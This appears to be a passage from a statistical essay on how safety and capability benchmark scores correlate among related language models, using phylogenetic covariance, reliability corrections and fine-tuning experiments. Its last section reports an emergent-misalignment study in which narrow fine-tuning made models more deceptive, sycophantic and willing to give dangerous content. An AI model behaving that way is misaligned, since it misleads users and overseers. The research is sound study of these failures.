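
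One study ran a separate principal component analysis on the fine-tuned descendants of each of the eight most common base models and compared the three main dimensions. On its measure of distance, where 0 means the same dimensions, descendants of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B are only 0.02 from descendants of Meta's Llama-3-8B but 0.31 from descendants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, in the same family. The smallest models may be guessing on the harder benchmarks, which could explain the larger distance. But descendants of Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B, are just as far from Qwen2.5-7B's descendants. Neither developer nor family would have been a good guide to which models have similar dimensions.

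Jin and colleagues then fitted a causal model to the descendants of four bases, treating the base as a common cause of all abilities. In this model, general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics. Since fine-tuning can change instruction following directly, they could test the second link by experiment:

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Hard mathematics, before and after |
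|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16%, 63% | 13%, 12% |

Mathematics improved only in the Qwen models. Jin and colleagues consider the results supportive, partly because the fitted link was stronger for Qwen than for Llama. A sceptic could equally say that the link did not appear in two of the four base models. The link from general reasoning to instruction following is even less secure, because Jin and colleagues found that it changed when they added two more base models. Controlling for the base model removes one large confounder, but the remaining correlations still need to be tested experimentally.

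All six of these benchmarks measure capability. For safety, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested 26 models from 14 organisations on a large set of tasks in *Libra-Leaderboard* and correlated each model's results with every other model's. Models from the same organisation had more similar results, but GLM, DeepSeek, Yi and Qwen models also formed a cluster, even though they come from different companies. Li and colleagues point out that these models are bilingual in the same languages, and suspect more generally that safety depends heavily on training data. If so, even a complete record of who fine-tuned whose model would not explain all of the similarity between models.

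#### A covariance matrix from a tree

Biologists who compare species have the same problem, because closely related species resemble each other by descent. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing each species with its nearest relative. The analyst takes the difference between two sister species in each trait and scales it by how long ago they split. The analyst then compares their estimated common ancestor with the next branch in the same way, and so on down the tree. If traits drift randomly along the branches, these differences are independent, and an ordinary correlation between the differences in two traits is valid.

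An equivalent method puts the expected covariance of every pair into a matrix *V* and estimates the coefficients by generalised least squares:

*b* = (*X*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*X*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*y*

For language models, *y* would hold the safety scores, and *X* would hold a column of ones and a column of capability scores. Multiplying by *V*⁻¹ reduces the weight of models with many close relatives. A random intercept for each family is the special case in which every pair of models within a family has the same covariance and models from different families have none.

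Jäger, who added such a tree to his study of human languages, sets the covariance of languages *i* and *j* to

(*σ*²/2*λ*) e^(−*λt*ᵢⱼ)

where *t*ᵢⱼ is the length of the path between them on the tree, *σ* is the size of the random changes and *λ* determines how quickly resemblance fades. Applied to AI models with *λ* = 0.5, two sizes from one family at a distance of 1 would have an expected correlation of 0.61. Two generations from one developer at a distance of 3 would have 0.22, and models from unrelated developers at a distance of 8 would have 0.02.

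The tree may be less useful than it seems. In Jäger's data on prefixes and prepositions, family intercepts improved the fit by a log Bayes factor of about 170 over treating languages as independent, and the tree improved it by only another 27, though both gains are decisive by the usual standards. Jäger also cautions that his tree leaves out borrowing between neighbouring languages. Distillation is a similar kind of borrowing between model lineages. Animal breeders account for an animal's two parents by averaging the parents' covariances with every other animal, and an analyst could do the same for a distilled model. But equal weights suit animals because each parent contributes half the genes, and nobody knows what share of a distilled model's refusals comes from its teacher.

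Developers often do not disclose a model's ancestry, so an analyst may have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, used a method from genetics to do this for 111 open and 45 closed models. They gave each model 128 fragments of text, sampled 32 continuations of each, and counted how often two models produced the same first four characters. For five descendants of Mistral 7B with a known history, the resulting family tree was exactly right when the fragments came from mathematical texts. With fragments of code, it had the right branches but the wrong root.

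Yax and colleagues also used these similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, for families left out of the fitting. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68 overall and 0.64 among models within a family. Output similarity therefore helps predict how benchmark scores differ even within a family, as a covariance matrix requires.

Yax and colleagues did not use their tree in a regression, and there are some obstacles to doing so. Their method puts every model at the tip of a branch, even Mistral 7B, which is an ancestor of others in the sample. The chat interfaces of closed models add hidden text to the prompt, which distorts the comparison. OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models also ended up close together, probably because their developers all used versions of the same web crawl, so similar output does not prove descent. This last point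 may not matter for a regression, because *V* has to describe how alike models are, whatever the reason.

### Measurement error within a family

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between models. Suppose a safety score has a true variance of 100 and an error variance of 5. Its reliability across all models is 100/105, or 0.95. If 80% of the true variance lies between developers, only 20 remains within them, while the error variance is still 5. The reliability within developers is then 20/25, or 0.80.

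Errors that are unrelated to each other pull a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*_x *R*_y)

where *R*_x and *R*_y are the reliabilities of the two scores. If both scores have the variances above and the true correlation is 0.6 at every level, an analyst will on average find these values:

| Models compared | True variance | Reliability | Observed correlation |
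|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Same developer | 20 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Same family, if three-quarters of the 20 lies between generations | 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The true relation never changed, but a reader who saw the correlation fall from 0.57 to 0.30 might conclude that differences between developers had inflated it.

An error variance of 5 is realistic, since a refusal rate of 70% on 400 independent prompts has a variance of 5.25 squared percentage points from sampling alone. The test setup can add more. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested models on the same 3,679 questions in 26 valid configurations, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 45.8% to 64.5%. A family intercept would remove any shift that a configuration caused equally in every model in the family, but shifts that differ between models would remain as error.

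The most direct remedy is a longer test. Doubling it to 800 prompts would halve the sampling variance and raise the within-developer correlation from 0.48 to about 0.53. The extra prompts are worthwhile for comparing models from the same developer, though they hardly improve an estimate of the industry's average refusal rate. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate reliability by splitting the test in half, then divide the observed correlation by √(*R*_x *R*_y). This raises 0.48 back to 0.60 but widens the margin of error in the same proportion. The analyst has to use the within-developer reliability, because dividing by the overall 0.95 would correct almost nothing.

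These formulas assume that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same language model grades both tests and overrates answers in one model's style, both of that model's scores go up and the correlation may be too high.

#### Narrow ranges and full marks

A correlation can shrink within a family even when both scores are perfectly accurate. If the spread of capability is half as large as in the full sample, while the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.35. The slope itself does not change, so analysts should report slopes alongside correlations when they compare groups with different ranges. (Error in the capability score does flatten the slope.)

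Saturated benchmarks are more difficult to deal with, and the only real remedy is to use harder prompts. In Li and colleagues' results, models averaged above 0.9 on about a third of the safety tasks. Suppose the true refusal rates in a family are evenly spread between 97% and 99%, and each model answers 400 prompts. Chance then produces more variance in the scores than the true differences do, and the reliability is about 0.4. Including such a family in a fixed-effects regression also flattens the common slope, because its scores have little room to rise with capability.

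### When company practice is the mechanism

Suppose a company wants its models to resist jailbreaks and hires a team to attack them before release. The team also notices false answers, so all of the company's later models become more truthful. Work on one safety property has then improved another, but through the company's practice rather than anything inside a single model.

Suppose that across companies, a gain of 10 points in jailbreak resistance raises truthfulness by 5 points, 4 through company-wide practices and 1 directly. A regression with developer fixed effects would estimate only the 1 point, because the intercepts absorb whatever a company does for all its models. Statisticians call this over-control, which means adjusting for a step in the causal chain. A covariance matrix built from a family tree of models can cause the same problem, since it also discounts what related models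 have in common.

The data would look the same if jailbreak resistance had no effect on practice and rich companies spent more on both properties. In that case, the intercepts remove a confounder and 1 point is the right answer. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what the companies did and in what order.

Jäger essentially ruled out a direct causal link between a language's number of speakers and its number of sounds because the correlation disappeared within language families. That reasoning works for languages because no one manages a language family such as Indo-European. The developer of a model family such as Claude or Qwen can respond to one test result by changing the training of every later model, so a within-developer correlation of zero is weaker evidence against a causal link than a within-family correlation of zero is in linguistics.

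As before, the right figure depends on the question, and a lawmaker asks a different one from a buyer or a developer:

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Are models that do well on test A likely to do well on test B, whatever the reason? | Pooled correlation |
| If a developer changes one model's result on A and leaves its other practices alone, will B change? | Within-family correlation or slope, subject to the problems above |
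| If a law made companies improve on A, would B improve as well? | Neither is enough |

For the legal question, the within-family slope leaves out the effect of company practice, while the pooled slope mixes that effect with those of budgets and everything else that differs between companies. Comparing test results from before and after a rule that applied to only some companies would give better evidence.

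### Changing the recipe on one starting model

When an experimenter trains several versions of one model, the versions share the same pretraining, architecture and developer, so differences between them must come from the further training or from chance. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) includes 20 versions of Qwen2.5-7B that vary the training data, the number of training steps, the size of the trainable add-on and the random seed. It also includes ten versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy on school mathematics fell from 63% to between 14% and 41% after further training. The training recipe can evidently change scores a great deal even when the base model stays the same, although these experiments measured only capability.

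*Beyond the Leaderboard* compares Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further on preferences between answers. Internal features related to safety mechanisms increased by 32.8%, while those related to managing hallucinations fell by 68.5%. The same training may therefore strengthen one safety property and weaken another. However, this is only one pair of models, and the percentages measure internal features rather than behaviour.

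The experiment by Domingues and colleagues is much larger and measures behaviour. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned each of the eight models on 13 such data sets, which gave 104 versions, and tested eight behaviours with 3,202 items. The procedure for each version was as follows:

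1. They removed test items from the same subject area as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code got no credit or blame for writing malware.
2. Two language models from different companies graded the answers, and Domingues and colleagues averaged the results.
3. If *r* is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, the shift is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).
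4. For 12 of the 13 data sets, they also trained a control version on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls hardly shifted at all, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning as such can explain the results.

Subtracting *r* removes whatever level of safety a model inherited from its developer, its generation or its ancestors. These are the average shifts for five of the models:

| Starting model | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
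|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |

The same training data made both Gemma models much more deceptive but hardly more sycophantic, while it made all three behaviours worse in Ministral. Some of Ministral's shift may be a loss of ability, because its capability scores fell by 6.7 points. The deception figures also make the increases look larger than they are, because between 46% and 70% of answers were already deceptive before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B's 0.425 is therefore a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

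Across the 104 versions, scores on a standard test with eight open-ended questions account for about 60% of the variation in the eight shifts. They account for 79% of the variation in hostility to humans but only 28% in deception. This suggests a general tendency to become worse, along with much variation specific to each behaviour. However, these percentages pool all eight starting models, which differ greatly in how easily they shift, so part of the shared variation could reflect those differences. Subtracting each starting model's average over the 13 data sets would show whether data that makes a given model more sycophantic also makes it more deceptive.

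Domingues and colleagues used one random seed per combination, so their margins of error cover the choice of test items but not random variation between training runs. They also studied training that damages safety. Developers mostly want to know about training that improves it, which may not have the opposite effects. A direct test would give copies of the same starting model refusal training, sycophancy training, both or neither, and measure all the safety scores for each copy. With three seeds and eight starting models from different developers, that would take 96 training runs, slightly fewer than the 104 that Domingues and colleagues did before adding controls.
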